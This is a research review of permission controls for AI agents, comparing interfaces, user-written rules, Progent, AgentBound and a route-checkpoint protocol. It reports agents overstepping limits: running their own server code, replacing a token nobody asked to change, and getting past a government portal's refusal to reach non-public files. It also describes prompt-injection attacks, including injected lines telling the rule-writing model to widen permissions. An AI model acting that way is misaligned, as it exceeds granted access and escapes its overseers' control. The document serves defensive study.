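Better instructions helped the graphical agent less than better commands helped the command-line agent. On 176 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5.4 which menus to open and in what order. It finished about 21% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. It apparently still struggled to find the controls on the screen and keep track of its progress.

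Together, the two studies suggest that the range of available operations matters more than whether an agent clicks or types commands. A graphical interface already offers a wide range of operations because a company built it for people to do their whole job, but someone has to build that same range into a set of commands or tools.

### How much of an application can an agent call?

Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, measured how often software makers provide callable counterparts to their products' capabilities. Peng defines a capability as something a user would recognise as a useful function in its own right. "Export video as MP4" counts, but "click the export button" doesn't. A capability has a callable counterpart if the maker officially supports a stable way for a program to do the same thing, such as an API, an MCP tool or a command. Controlling the graphical interface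 with software doesn't count.

The study covered 30 products in five groups:

| Group | Products |
|---|---|
| Creative | Canva, Miro, Figma, Blender, DaVinci Resolve, CapCut |
| Productivity | Slack, Asana, Todoist, Trello, Airtable, Notion |
| Developer | GitHub, GitLab, Jira, Vercel, Linear, Sentry |
| Business | Stripe, HubSpot, Zendesk, Shopify, Mailchimp, QuickBooks Online |
| Open-source | Outline, Gitea, Nextcloud, ERPNext, Plane, BookStack |

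A language model drafted a list of capabilities from each product's documentation, and an expert corrected the list and looked for counterparts outside the graphical interface. Of the 1,299 capabilities, 156 (12.0%) were available only through the graphical interface. Another 214 (16.5%) had a partial counterpart, such as an API that could read data but not change it. The remaining 71.5% had a full counterpart.

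The gaps were largest in creative software. The video editor CapCut had almost no functions that a program could call. In productivity software, programs could often create and edit records but couldn't use features for analysis or administration. GitHub had the highest overall score.

The 12% probably understates the problem for software in general, because Peng selected only products with public developer documentation. The scores also reflect one expert's judgement, although the study publishes the evidence for each one.

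Permissions were less developed than functions. Of the 1,143 capabilities that a program could call at least in part, 490 (42.9%) had no safety information beyond a login or a scope, so nothing marked an operation as destructive. Blender, a 3D graphics program, lets scripts do nearly everything a user can, but has no scopes to restrict them.

Peng argues that everything a person can do in a graphical interface should also be available to agents in a callable form, with suitable safety controls. Bechard and colleagues also recommend that APIs match what users can do. This would make agents more useful and their requests easier to check. But if a company adds operations without adding separate permissions for them, every existing broad token will allow more than before.

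### Three reasons an agent can't do something

Suppose Ana's agent fails to delete a project. The cause could be any of these:

| Cause | What happens | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing operation | None of the agent's tools deletes projects | It may get the same result by combining other operations |
| Refused permission | The service rejects the request because the token doesn't allow deletion | None, as long as the agent has no other way in |
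| Model failure | The agent writes a faulty request or picks the wrong menu | It is more likely to succeed |

A benchmark records all three as failed tasks. The difference matters for safety because only a refused permission still protects the project when Ana switches to a better model.

Agents in two of the studies found ways around missing operations, so leaving an operation out may not be an effective safeguard. BookStack, which hosts documentation, has a button for restoring an earlier version of a page but no such function in its API. In a test by Peng, an agent restored the old text by editing the page. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the tool-use agent in the office study needed data that none of its tools could read. It used a script-creation tool to run its own code on the server, with all the privileges of its credential. Bechard and colleagues point out that such code is harder to audit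 than the request it replaces.

Peng also tested 19 tasks that had no corresponding callable operation, and three models completed none of them. This is weak evidence that a missing operation stops an agent, because Peng had told the agents to say they couldn't do such tasks instead of improvising. A company can also add the missing operation later, as Railway did with its MCP server.

Model failure is an even less dependable limit. ServiceNow lets administrators act as another user, and the terminal agent failed all ten tasks that required this, whichever model it used. The agent sent a request that looked correct and got a success response, but nothing changed because the feature relies on browser cookies. According to Bechard and colleagues, a program could capture and reuse those cookies, but none of their agents worked this out. The web agent completed 95% of the same tasks by clicking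 through the user menu.

Repeated attempts also weaken this barrier, because an attacker who can try several times may need only one success. The ServiceNow benchmark has 33 types of task, each with ten variations. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed all ten variations for only 40.6% of the types, so a company could not leave it unsupervised. But it completed at least one variation for 96.9%.

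Better models narrow this gap. Peng found that of 58 tasks an API did support, the small open model Gemma 4 completed 45 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 56. With poorer documentation, which listed only addresses and methods without field names or examples, Opus 4.8 still completed 50. A company that leaves a dangerous function undocumented is therefore relying on the model not to guess how it works.

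Denying a permission blocks an agent regardless of what the model knows or how well it plans, as long as the service checks every way to get the same result and the agent doesn't find a stronger credential. The system also has to enforce the denial. In the desktop study, Zhou and colleagues relied on instructions alone to stop the agents editing files directly, so the restriction worked only if the model obeyed.

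Zhu and Cai similarly distinguish between an agent that chooses better actions, one that can take more kinds of action, and one whose actions are better authorised, checked and contained. Their review of research up to August 2026 found that studies often document the first two improvements more directly than the third. The three comparisons here fit that pattern, since none tested what happens when a service refuses a request because the agent lacks permission.

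### Did the studies measure harm?

Zhou and colleagues reported success and time, and Peng reported success, but neither counted harmful side effects. Bechard and colleagues ran no attacks either, but they examined the requests that the terminal and tool-use agents sent, looking for changes nobody had asked for.

Unrequested changes were rare. Some tasks only asked for information, so any change to the platform was unrequested. The terminal agent made or attempted one in 9 of 465 such runs, and the tool-use agent in 2 of 466. This suggests that the narrower interface is safer, but there were too few cases to establish it. In the clearest case, a task asked for the token that a GitLab user needs to read a news feed. Three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one, which could have cut off any program still using the old one.

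The researchers couldn't include the web agent in this comparison because their logs didn't distinguish a click that submits a form from one that opens a menu. They also examined requests rather than the final state of the platform, so they could have missed indirect effects. Each unwanted change in these tests affected only one record, but a similar change in a real company might trigger an approval or a payment.

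The benchmark's scoring could miss such mistakes. In one run, the terminal agent created two problem reports when the task called for one. The scoring program counted the task as a success because it checked only whether a matching report existed.

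## Tests of finer permissions

The comparisons in the previous section changed only the agent's interface. Other studies change its permissions and count how many actions outside the task still go through.

### Rules that users write themselves

In August 2026, Yan ran an online experiment with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. The day's stated goals required 11 of them. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the participant had asked for.

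Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approving every action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions one by one.
- **Automatic review.** A model had judged each action before the study. It let 8 run and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, belonged to none of the four and ran automatically.

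| | Every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic review group, but that gap was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving each action, but did not reliably reduce total time.

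The permission controls barely reduced the assistant's usefulness. It completed 94.1% of required actions when people approved each one and 96.9% with automatic review, and its completion rate also stayed high with standing rules.

The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them.

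That approval rate of 67% compares with 40% among people who approved every action. Selection could explain part of the difference, since anyone who chose "never" didn't see a prompt to refuse. But it can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% in the table already includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

### Were the rules too coarse?

The four categories were broad, and three of them mixed required actions with overreach:

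| Category | Required | Overreach | People who chose "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Airport ride, $35 | Travel insurance, $12; lounge pass, $25 | 31 of 35 |
| Send or publish | Dinner reply, message to roommate, meeting invitation | Call to the airport, public post about the trip | 31 of 35 |
| Delete | Promotional email, duplicate itinerary | Old work timesheet | 29 of 35 |
| Access private information | None | Bank transactions, private messages | 23 of 35 |

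For a participant who wanted every required action done without prompts, the best available rules would have been "never" for private information and "allow" for the rest. These would have blocked only 2 of the 7 overreach actions. Choosing "never" everywhere would have blocked all 7, but also 6 of the 11 required actions. A narrower rule, such as one allowing up to $40 for transport, could have permitted the airport ride and blocked the lounge pass.

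So the experiment is better evidence about rules set in advance than about fine permissions. Approving every action is the finest control of the three, and it blocked the most. Coarseness is only part of the explanation. "Never" for private information would have had no downside that day, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. The participants were setting a general rule without knowing which cases it would cover.

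The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and a session took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the other groups were full, which weakens the randomisation. But among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approving every action was larger, at 25 points.

Overreach isn't always harmful either. Of the people who approved every action, 88% accepted the call to the airport to confirm their flight, which many travellers would welcome. But reading private messages is harder to defend, and 35% of the people who approved every action accepted it, compared with 74% of those who had written rules and saw the prompt.

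The experiment used fixed categories that Yan had checked by hand. A real product would need software to identify which tools spend money or delete things. Yan's prototype uses a model to classify each tool from its name, description and arguments. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

### Progent: rules about a tool's arguments

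Progent moves most of the work of writing rules from the user to a model. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a check that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and can set conditions on its arguments. Here is one in simplified form:

```
allow send_slack_msg
when { to == "alice" }
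fallback return "Not allowed. Try another tool or argument."
```

When the agent calls a tool, Progent does the following:

1. It collects the rules for that tool and puts the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules.
2. It fills in the actual arguments and looks for the first rule whose conditions hold.
3. If that rule allows the call, the tool runs. If the rule forbids it, Progent carries out the fallback, which can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message.
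4. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

These steps don't use a language model, so an attacker can't get past them by misleading a model with an injected instruction. The conditions can also compare values, so Progent could directly express a $200 limit on purchases, which AC4A can't.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The rules may then need to change as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user whose Slack name is alice asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email:

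| What happens | Proposed change to the rules | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the task | Allow a search for that one email | First set of rules |
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion |
| The agent looks up the user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages to alice only | Narrowing |
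| An email says to forward the inbox to a stranger | Possibly, also allow sending email | Expansion |

Progent automatically applies changes that narrow an agent's permissions, but changes that expand them need approval. A change is a narrowing if the proposed rules allow only calls that the current rules already allow. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. For each tool, the solver searches for a call that the proposed rules would allow and the current rules would not.

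Suppose the current rule allows payments of up to $100. Lowering the limit to $50 narrows the permission, because every payment the new rule allows was already allowed. Raising it to $200 expands the permission, because it would allow a $150 payment that the current rule blocks. Replacing one permitted recipient with another also expands it, even though the number of recipients stays the same, because the agent could now pay someone it couldn't pay before.

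### How well did Progent work?

The main tests used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, which hide an attacker's instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote the rules, except where the table names another agent.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
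| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, agent using Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, agent using Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

With GPT-4o, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. With other models, when there was no attack, Progent left task completion unchanged or reduced it slightly.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models resist more injections unaided, so their results may be closer to those in the last two rows. There, Progent still stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, but there were far fewer such attacks.

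Shi and colleagues also tested a coarser filter, which keeps only the tools a task needs and doesn't check their arguments. It let through more attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks. Such a filter has to either remove a tool such as `send_email` or allow it for every recipient. Progent can also revise its rules during a task, so its argument checks may not account for the whole difference.

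In the main tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically, to imitate a user who approves everything. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rates depended on GPT-4o writing sensible rules. The first set of rules, with no later changes, had cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion gave the lowest attack success rate of any automatic setting.

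With a human reviewer, the rate fell to zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject an attacker's address. That assumption seems optimistic for ordinary users, since participants across Yan's three groups approved about half of the overreach they were asked about.

Shi and colleagues also tested three attacks on Progent itself. One added a line telling the model to update the rules and permit the tools the attacker needed. Another used an if-then instruction addressed to the model that updates the rules, and the third used a program that searches for effective injections. All three raised the attack success rate only marginally, even with every expansion accepted. The results are encouraging, but Progent's designers chose the attacks, and an outside attacker with more time might find better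 ones.

The figures also exclude two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop these because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. It also doesn't check text that the agent writes for the user. In the Slack example, the rule fixes the recipient but not the content of the message, so an injected email could still make the summary false.

### AgentBound: permissions for the server

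Progent limits what an agent asks its tools to do. The tools themselves may also be malicious, and an MCP server on the user's machine normally has all of the user's access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each server in a container and gives it only the permissions listed in a manifest, like the one a phone app uses to declare that it needs the camera.

A server's manifest might list reading files and connecting to the internet. The user specifies which folder and web address, and the container blocks access to everything else. These specific limits matter more than the manifest's general permissions. Among 296 popular servers, 83% needed the network, 80% needed environment variables and 74% needed to read files. A server with all three permissions and no further limits could read a stored token and send it to a stranger.

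The manifest also distinguishes writing from deleting, but a folder in the container can only be read-only or read-write. A server allowed to edit a folder can therefore also delete its contents, as in the example at the start.

Bühler and colleagues tried AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It blocked the attacks in 8, missed those in 5 and stopped some of those in the last. Two cases show the difference:

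- A maps server secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's. AgentBound blocked the connection, because the server could reach only Google's.
- A server for telling the time had a description that told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments to another address. AgentBound missed this, because the time server did nothing forbidden. The payment went through a separate wallet server that was allowed to make payments.

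A rule about the recipient, like those Progent uses, could have blocked that payment. The two systems protect against different failures, so a user who installs unfamiliar servers has reason to use both.

The container added at most about 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each operation. Someone has to write the manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had a model draft them from each server's code. They sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers, most of whom didn't reply. Developers accepted 17 drafts and rejected four.

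In a separate check of 48 servers, the drafts agreed with manifests written by hand on 96.5% of entries. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which somebody is likely to notice when the server stops working. The tests covered attacks, speed and the accuracy of the manifests, but not how often an ordinary task would fail because of a missing permission.

### What proposals and products offer

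These systems belong to a larger group. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let permissions differ from one user to another, and looked for three qualities:

- Low effort for the user, which 12 proposals aimed for, usually by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them.
- A formal specification, so that each rule has an exact meaning. 11 had one.
- Deterministic enforcement, which gives the same answer every time for the same request. 12 had it.

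No proposal fully combined reduced effort, deterministic enforcement and formal rules. Of the 12 that reduced effort, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. AC4A came close but doesn't formally define its rules. PRUDENTIA, which tracks where sensitive data goes, also came close, but it prompts the user for a decision on every request.

Michael and Roesner assessed an August 2025 version of Progent and classed it as a system in which users write the rules. In the version described above, a model writes them, which arguably brings Progent close to having all three qualities. However, if the model misunderstands the task, exact rules and reliable enforcement can't correct the mistake.

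Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

The five commercial agents did better on this, but they had problems beyond the choice between frequent prompts and opaque automatic reviewers. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval every time an action needed permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser and opened Gmail there without asking, although chat mode needed permission to use the same mailbox.

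Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the setting for that action was "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. They had asked for the draft, so it did no harm, but a user who chooses that setting expects a prompt. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, they couldn't find a way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. The agent still had that access if the user reopened the session.

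This was a hands-on review of settings and didn't count attacks or mistakes. It covered only the versions available at the time, and these products change often.

### Do finer permissions make people careless?

The main objection to finer permissions is that more prompts lead to careless approval. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers somewhat supports this, since the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

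In Yan's results, the people who saw the most prompts refused the most overreach, and those who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but approved a larger share of them. This complicates the objection, because it shows that cutting the number of prompts won't by itself make people more careful with the rest. It doesn't disprove fatigue, since eighteen prompts in one short session can't show how people behave after months of use.

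Designers have three main ways to reduce the burden, and each gives something up.

**Software can infer the rules.** In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes were expansions that needed approval. But the user gives up some control, because a model decides what the request implies. Inference works best when the request is specific. "Send Ana the June report" names a recipient and a file, but "do what the email says" leaves both to a message that an attacker may have written. The agent then has to ask for more permissions when its information is least trustworthy. Rejecting all expansions is safe but can leave the task unfinished, while accepting them all removes the guarantee that permissions only shrink.

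Systems can **reuse earlier approvals** to save prompts. MiniScope, for example, can remember that a user has allowed a scope. This assumes that the user would give the same answer again. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants what they would want in similar situations. For 56 overreach actions, a participant had answered "never" beforehand but then set an "ask" rule. When prompted, participants approved 24 of these actions. The study can't show whether they had sensibly reconsidered or simply clicked through, but in those 24 cases a stored answer would have given a different result.

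Reusing approvals more narrowly reduces this risk. According to Yan, a system called Conleash reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. Yan similarly suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the system could offer a rule allowing messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else. The number of prompts this avoids would depend on how often the agent messages the same people.

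**Safer defaults.** Yan's participants had to set every rule themselves, with no defaults. If the default for private information had been "never" and participants had kept it, the assistant would have blocked both attempts to read that information and still completed every required action. But the same default for spending would have blocked the airport ride. A strict default suits actions people rarely need, but for common ones it mostly leads to complaints or exceptions.

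For reversible actions, Yan proposes either a short countdown during which the user can cancel or a chance to undo the action afterwards. This spares the user a decision in most cases but, like Railway's 48-hour grace period, works only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

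## One action reachable by several routes

A system like Progent can enforce a precise rule, but only on the calls that pass through it. Many agents have a browser, a shell and an API token, and can make the same change with any of them. A route is one way to make a change, such as clicking a button, running a command or calling an API.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to give her colleague Ben read access to a repository called `website`. On an imaginary code-hosting service, the agent has three routes:

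```
Dialog:    Settings > Access > Add person     user: ben, role: Read
Command:   codehost grant website ben --role read
API call:  POST /repos/website/access         { "user": "ben", "role": "read" }
```

All three add the same entry to the list of people who can open the repository. Suppose Ana's browser has a check that lets the agent share only `website`, one of her ten repositories. If the agent follows an injected instruction to share `salaries` with a stranger, the browser blocks the dialog. But the agent can still run `codehost grant salaries stranger42 --role read`, which avoids the check because it never opens the dialog.

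An agent can take an action if at least one route allows it, so adding a route can only increase what the agent can do. In the notation of the first section, G is the union of what all the routes allow. If the browser lets the agent share one repository and the command line lets it share all ten, the agent can share all ten. A request must pass every check on its route, so adding a check can only reduce what the agent can do through that route.

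The agent at PocketOS used an unguarded route when it called Railway's API with a stray token. A script that calls a tool its server has hidden does the same. AC4A applies one set of permissions to API calls and browser actions, but those permissions would also need to cover shell commands.

### Agents that switch routes unprompted

An agent can look for another route even when no attacker is involved. Vuppala's test assistant tried to grant access itself instead of filing a request. Vuppala doesn't say in Biometric Update whether the attempt succeeded.

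In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around a refusal on an Australian government statistics portal and reached non-public files. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. This is hard to reconcile with the government's first account, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, in which the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with that agency and two others appeared "entirely normal".

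The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. But OpenAI took almost two months to notice the incident and another month to notify the agency. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that Australia will require AI companies to report such behaviour immediately.

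In July 2026, OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used credentials that outside organisations had left publicly exposed, according to OpenAI's technical report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The report attributes the attack to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

Three cases are too few to show how often agents do this. Both OpenAI cases involved internal models running without some of the usual safeguards, so released products may do it less often. Still, the Australian agent had an ordinary research task, and nobody had asked it to get past a refusal.

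### A list of routes and a checkpoint

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that makes one decision apply to every route. Part of the work happens before the agent starts.

The company first lists the routes, starting from the stored data that an action would change, here the access list, and working backwards to every button, command, API endpoint, script and MCP tool that can change it. Starting from the data makes it easier to spot a forgotten command than starting from the menus. For each route, the company records where it begins, which data it changes, and which software checks, interprets and executes its requests.

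Every route must then cross a checkpoint. The software draws the routes as a graph, removes the checkpoint and looks for any remaining path to the data:

```
dialog   ---> checkpoint ---> access list
command  ---> checkpoint ---> access list
API call ---> checkpoint ---> access list

command  -------------------> access list     bypass, so the setup fails
```

If anyone adds or changes a route, the company has to update the list and run the test again. Approvals issued under the old version stop working.

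### One description for every request

The checkpoint can't compare a click with a command directly, so it translates both into a common description of the effect. For Ben's access, all three routes should produce the same result:

```
who:         Ana's agent
operation:   grant access
resource:    website
recipient:   ben
details:     role = read
```

Zhu and Wang's version has ten fields. The other five cover the quantity, the purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the record that will change and the system that stores it. The checkpoint rejects any request that leaves a field out.

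The checkpoint also has to fill in default values before it decides. Suppose the API gives write access whenever a caller doesn't name a role. A request with only `{ "user": "ben" }` looks harmless, but its description must include `role = write`. The checkpoint would then refuse the request, because Ana allowed only read access.

The policy applies to this description regardless of which interface the request came from. If the dialog and the command could get different decisions for the same effect, an agent could use whichever was more lenient.

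### Tickets, the second check and the receipt

When the policy allows a request, the checkpoint issues a ticket, a record that permits this one action by this one route. Suppose the agent starts with the dialog and then changes its mind:

1. The agent fills in the dialog. The checkpoint translates the request, compares it with what Ana allowed, records the current state of the repository and issues a ticket for the dialog.
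2. The page hangs, so the agent runs the command and presents the same ticket.
3. The checkpoint refuses the command and cancels the ticket, which no longer works in the dialog either.
4. The agent requests a ticket for the command. The effect is the same, so the policy gives the same answer and the checkpoint issues one.
5. Immediately before the change, software next to the access list translates the command again and repeats the checks.
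6. The service adds Ben once and returns a receipt that records the state before and after.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed even after the policy has allowed the effect, because two routes with the same description can behave differently. The command might also email everyone on the project or apply the change to linked repositories, and the ten fields might not capture this. Railway's dashboard and API, for example, both deleted volumes, but only deletions made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. If a ticket worked on any route, an agent could get approval for the safer route and then use the riskier one.

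The route rule protects against translations that miss something. It would matter less if translation were perfect, because the description would then include any difference that mattered. The rule also leaves a record when an agent switches routes. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine calls for such a record because a blocked request shouldn't lead an agent to another route without anyone seeing or controlling the change.

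The check in step 5 matters because things can change after the checkpoint issues a ticket. Ana might withdraw her permission, or somebody might rename the repositories so that `website` refers to the one with the salaries. The software confirms that the permission is still valid, that the name still refers to the same repository, and that nobody has changed the record in the meantime. If any of these checks fails, it refuses and leaves the access list unchanged.

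The protocol reports a commit only if it has a valid receipt for the action, and a denial only if it stopped the request before any change. If the service may have acted but no receipt arrives, the result is "indeterminate". Without that third result, an agent might treat a lost reply as a failure and try another route. That would do little harm if the agent were adding Ben, but it could mean paying an invoice twice. All tickets for the same request therefore share an identifier, and the service carries out at most one of them.

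Zhu and Wang's software also checks combinations of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to message outsiders, but sending them the document's contents would be a leak. The software labels what the agent reads, keeps the label when the agent changes interface, and refuses any external message that uses confidential material unless the user has specifically allowed that disclosure.

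### What the test numbers mean

Zhu and Wang built a reference implementation of the protocol with invented data. It covers 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document, sending a message, cancelling a meeting and granting access. Each is available through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script and an MCP server, which makes 60 routes.

A program generated 1,732 scenarios. The researchers ran each one through two set-ups, one that called the checkpoint directly and one that sent it queued messages. This produced 3,464 traces, or records of a run:

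| Scenario | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted request | 960 | Committed |
| Forbidden request | 960 | Denied |
| Forbidden request, tried again by another route | 768 | Denied |
| Ticket for one route used on another | 192 | Committed after a fresh ticket |
| Target or its state changed after approval | 192 | Denied |
| Request from an interface not on the list | 192 | Denied |
| Confidential read followed by an external message | 200 | Denied |

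In total, there were 960 ordinary commits, 2,312 denials and 192 commits after a fresh ticket. The program that generated the scenarios fixed the right answer to each one in advance, and the protocol gave that answer every time. No language model chose the actions, so these figures aren't attack success rates. The two set-ups ran the same scenarios, so the second set of 1,732 traces mainly shows that the results don't depend on how the messages travel.

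The researchers also calculated how simpler controls would do on the 1,732 scenarios:

| Control | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A guard on the graphical interface only | 576 | 33.3% |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 1,440 | 83.1% |
| The full protocol | 1,732 | 100% |

The 576 are apparently the 480 permitted requests, which the guard had no reason to stop, and the 96 forbidden ones that came through the graphical interface. The guard never received those 96, so a stricter rule would not have stopped them. The shared policy missed 292 scenarios: 96 with a ticket moved between routes, 96 with a change after approval and 100 with a harmful combination.

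The percentages depend on how many scenarios of each type the researchers generated. With twice as many route switches, the shared policy would have scored lower without being any less safe. A company therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how much of its own risk a shared policy would remove.

Zhu and Wang also looked for flaws in the protocol itself. They damaged the route records in 24 ways, including by adding paths around the checkpoint, and the software rejected every damaged version. They then tested 168 faults around the moment of action, such as an expired permission, a reused ticket or a lost receipt, and each produced the intended result.

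### Routes that nobody listed

The guarantees apply only to the routes on the list. Zhu and Wang prove them from nine assumptions, including that the list matches the real system exactly. If developers forget a software library that writes directly to the access list, the library is missing from both the list of routes and the graph. The bypass test still passes, but an agent that finds the library can avoid the checkpoint.

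In the tests, the protocol denied requests from an unlisted interface, but those requests reached the checkpoint, whereas the forgotten library would never contact it. A software flaw creates the same problem, and nobody can list a flaw before discovering it.

An ordinary shell also fits the protocol badly, because the reference implementation accepts requests that already have separate, labelled fields and doesn't interpret free-form commands. Zhu and Wang write that a shell should either offer a restricted set of typed operations or stay outside the guarantee. Restricting it would remove much of the flexibility that makes a shell useful to a coding agent. A graphical interface would also have to be adapted, because the protocol requires a registered form with named fields and can't determine what a click on a screenshot will do.

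All of the evidence comes from the protocol's designers, who keep the code, scenarios and traces private, so nobody else can repeat the tests. They checked that the message formats of two public agent systems could work with the protocol, but did not run either system with it. They also did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent would fail to finish because of refused tickets and changes in state. The proofs and tests provide reasonable support for the design, but they do not show whether a company could keep its list of routes complete.

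### Checking at the resource itself

The dialog, the command and the API call all change the same access list, so the code-hosting service could put its main check there. Vuppala recommends this in Biometric Update, so that the same call fails whatever prompted it. Nobody would have to list the interfaces, and the check would also cover any new one from its first day. The service would still have to prevent other software from writing to the list directly.

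The weakness of this check is that it knows little about the task:

| | Check in the agent's software | Check at the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to every route? | Only to those it handles | Yes, if nothing can bypass it |
| Does it know what Ana asked for? | It can read her request | Only if the request carries that information |
| Can it tell the agent from Ana? | Yes | Only if the agent has its own identity |
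| Does it know what the agent did elsewhere? | Possibly | Usually not |

If the agent uses Ana's login, the service will let it share `salaries` with a stranger, because Ana may share all ten repositories. An agent account that can manage only `website` would prevent this on all three routes, provided the agent can't also get hold of Ana's login. But the agent could still share `website` with the stranger instead of Ben, because the account's permission doesn't limit who the repository can be shared with.

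The service also can't recognise a harmful combination of requests that spans several companies. If Ana's account reads a confidential file in her document store and sends a message through her mail provider, each company sees only its own request, which is legitimate by itself.

Passing details of the task to the resource would narrow the gap, as Vuppala's single-request permission does. In his hypothetical example, an employee named Emily wants to view a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and the system records the permission when she confirms. The request system accepts a matching submission once. If the reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

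Someone else then has to approve the request. A separate service reads the approved details from the stored record and ignores anything the agent says about them. The agent never sees this service's credential. Before changing Emily's access, the service checks that she is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. This resembles Zhu and Wang's second check, but Vuppala reports no measurements for the design.

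Emily's confirmation also provides no protection if the agent can press the button for her. For higher-risk requests, Vuppala suggests requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey (a login credential held on the user's device) or a biometric check.

Both designs need the service's cooperation. Ana, for instance, can't install a ticket system beside GitHub's access list. Her company could put a gateway in front of GitHub's API, but an agent with a logged-in browser could bypass it through the website. Until services accept this kind of detail about a task, customers have to combine an account with narrow permissions, which limit the agent on every route, with a check in the agent's software that uses the information about Ben.

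A check at the resource can also fail if the resource's own software is flawed. The Australian portal refused the agent, but the agent still reached the files. Vuppala therefore proposes testing the outcome as well as the refusal. In one of his tests, the agent is given a valid user and an urgent reason, and tries to grant the access directly. The application should refuse, and the tester then checks that the user's permissions haven't changed. Ana would have to repeat this test on Ben's repository through the dialog, the command and the API, and check the access list after each attempt.
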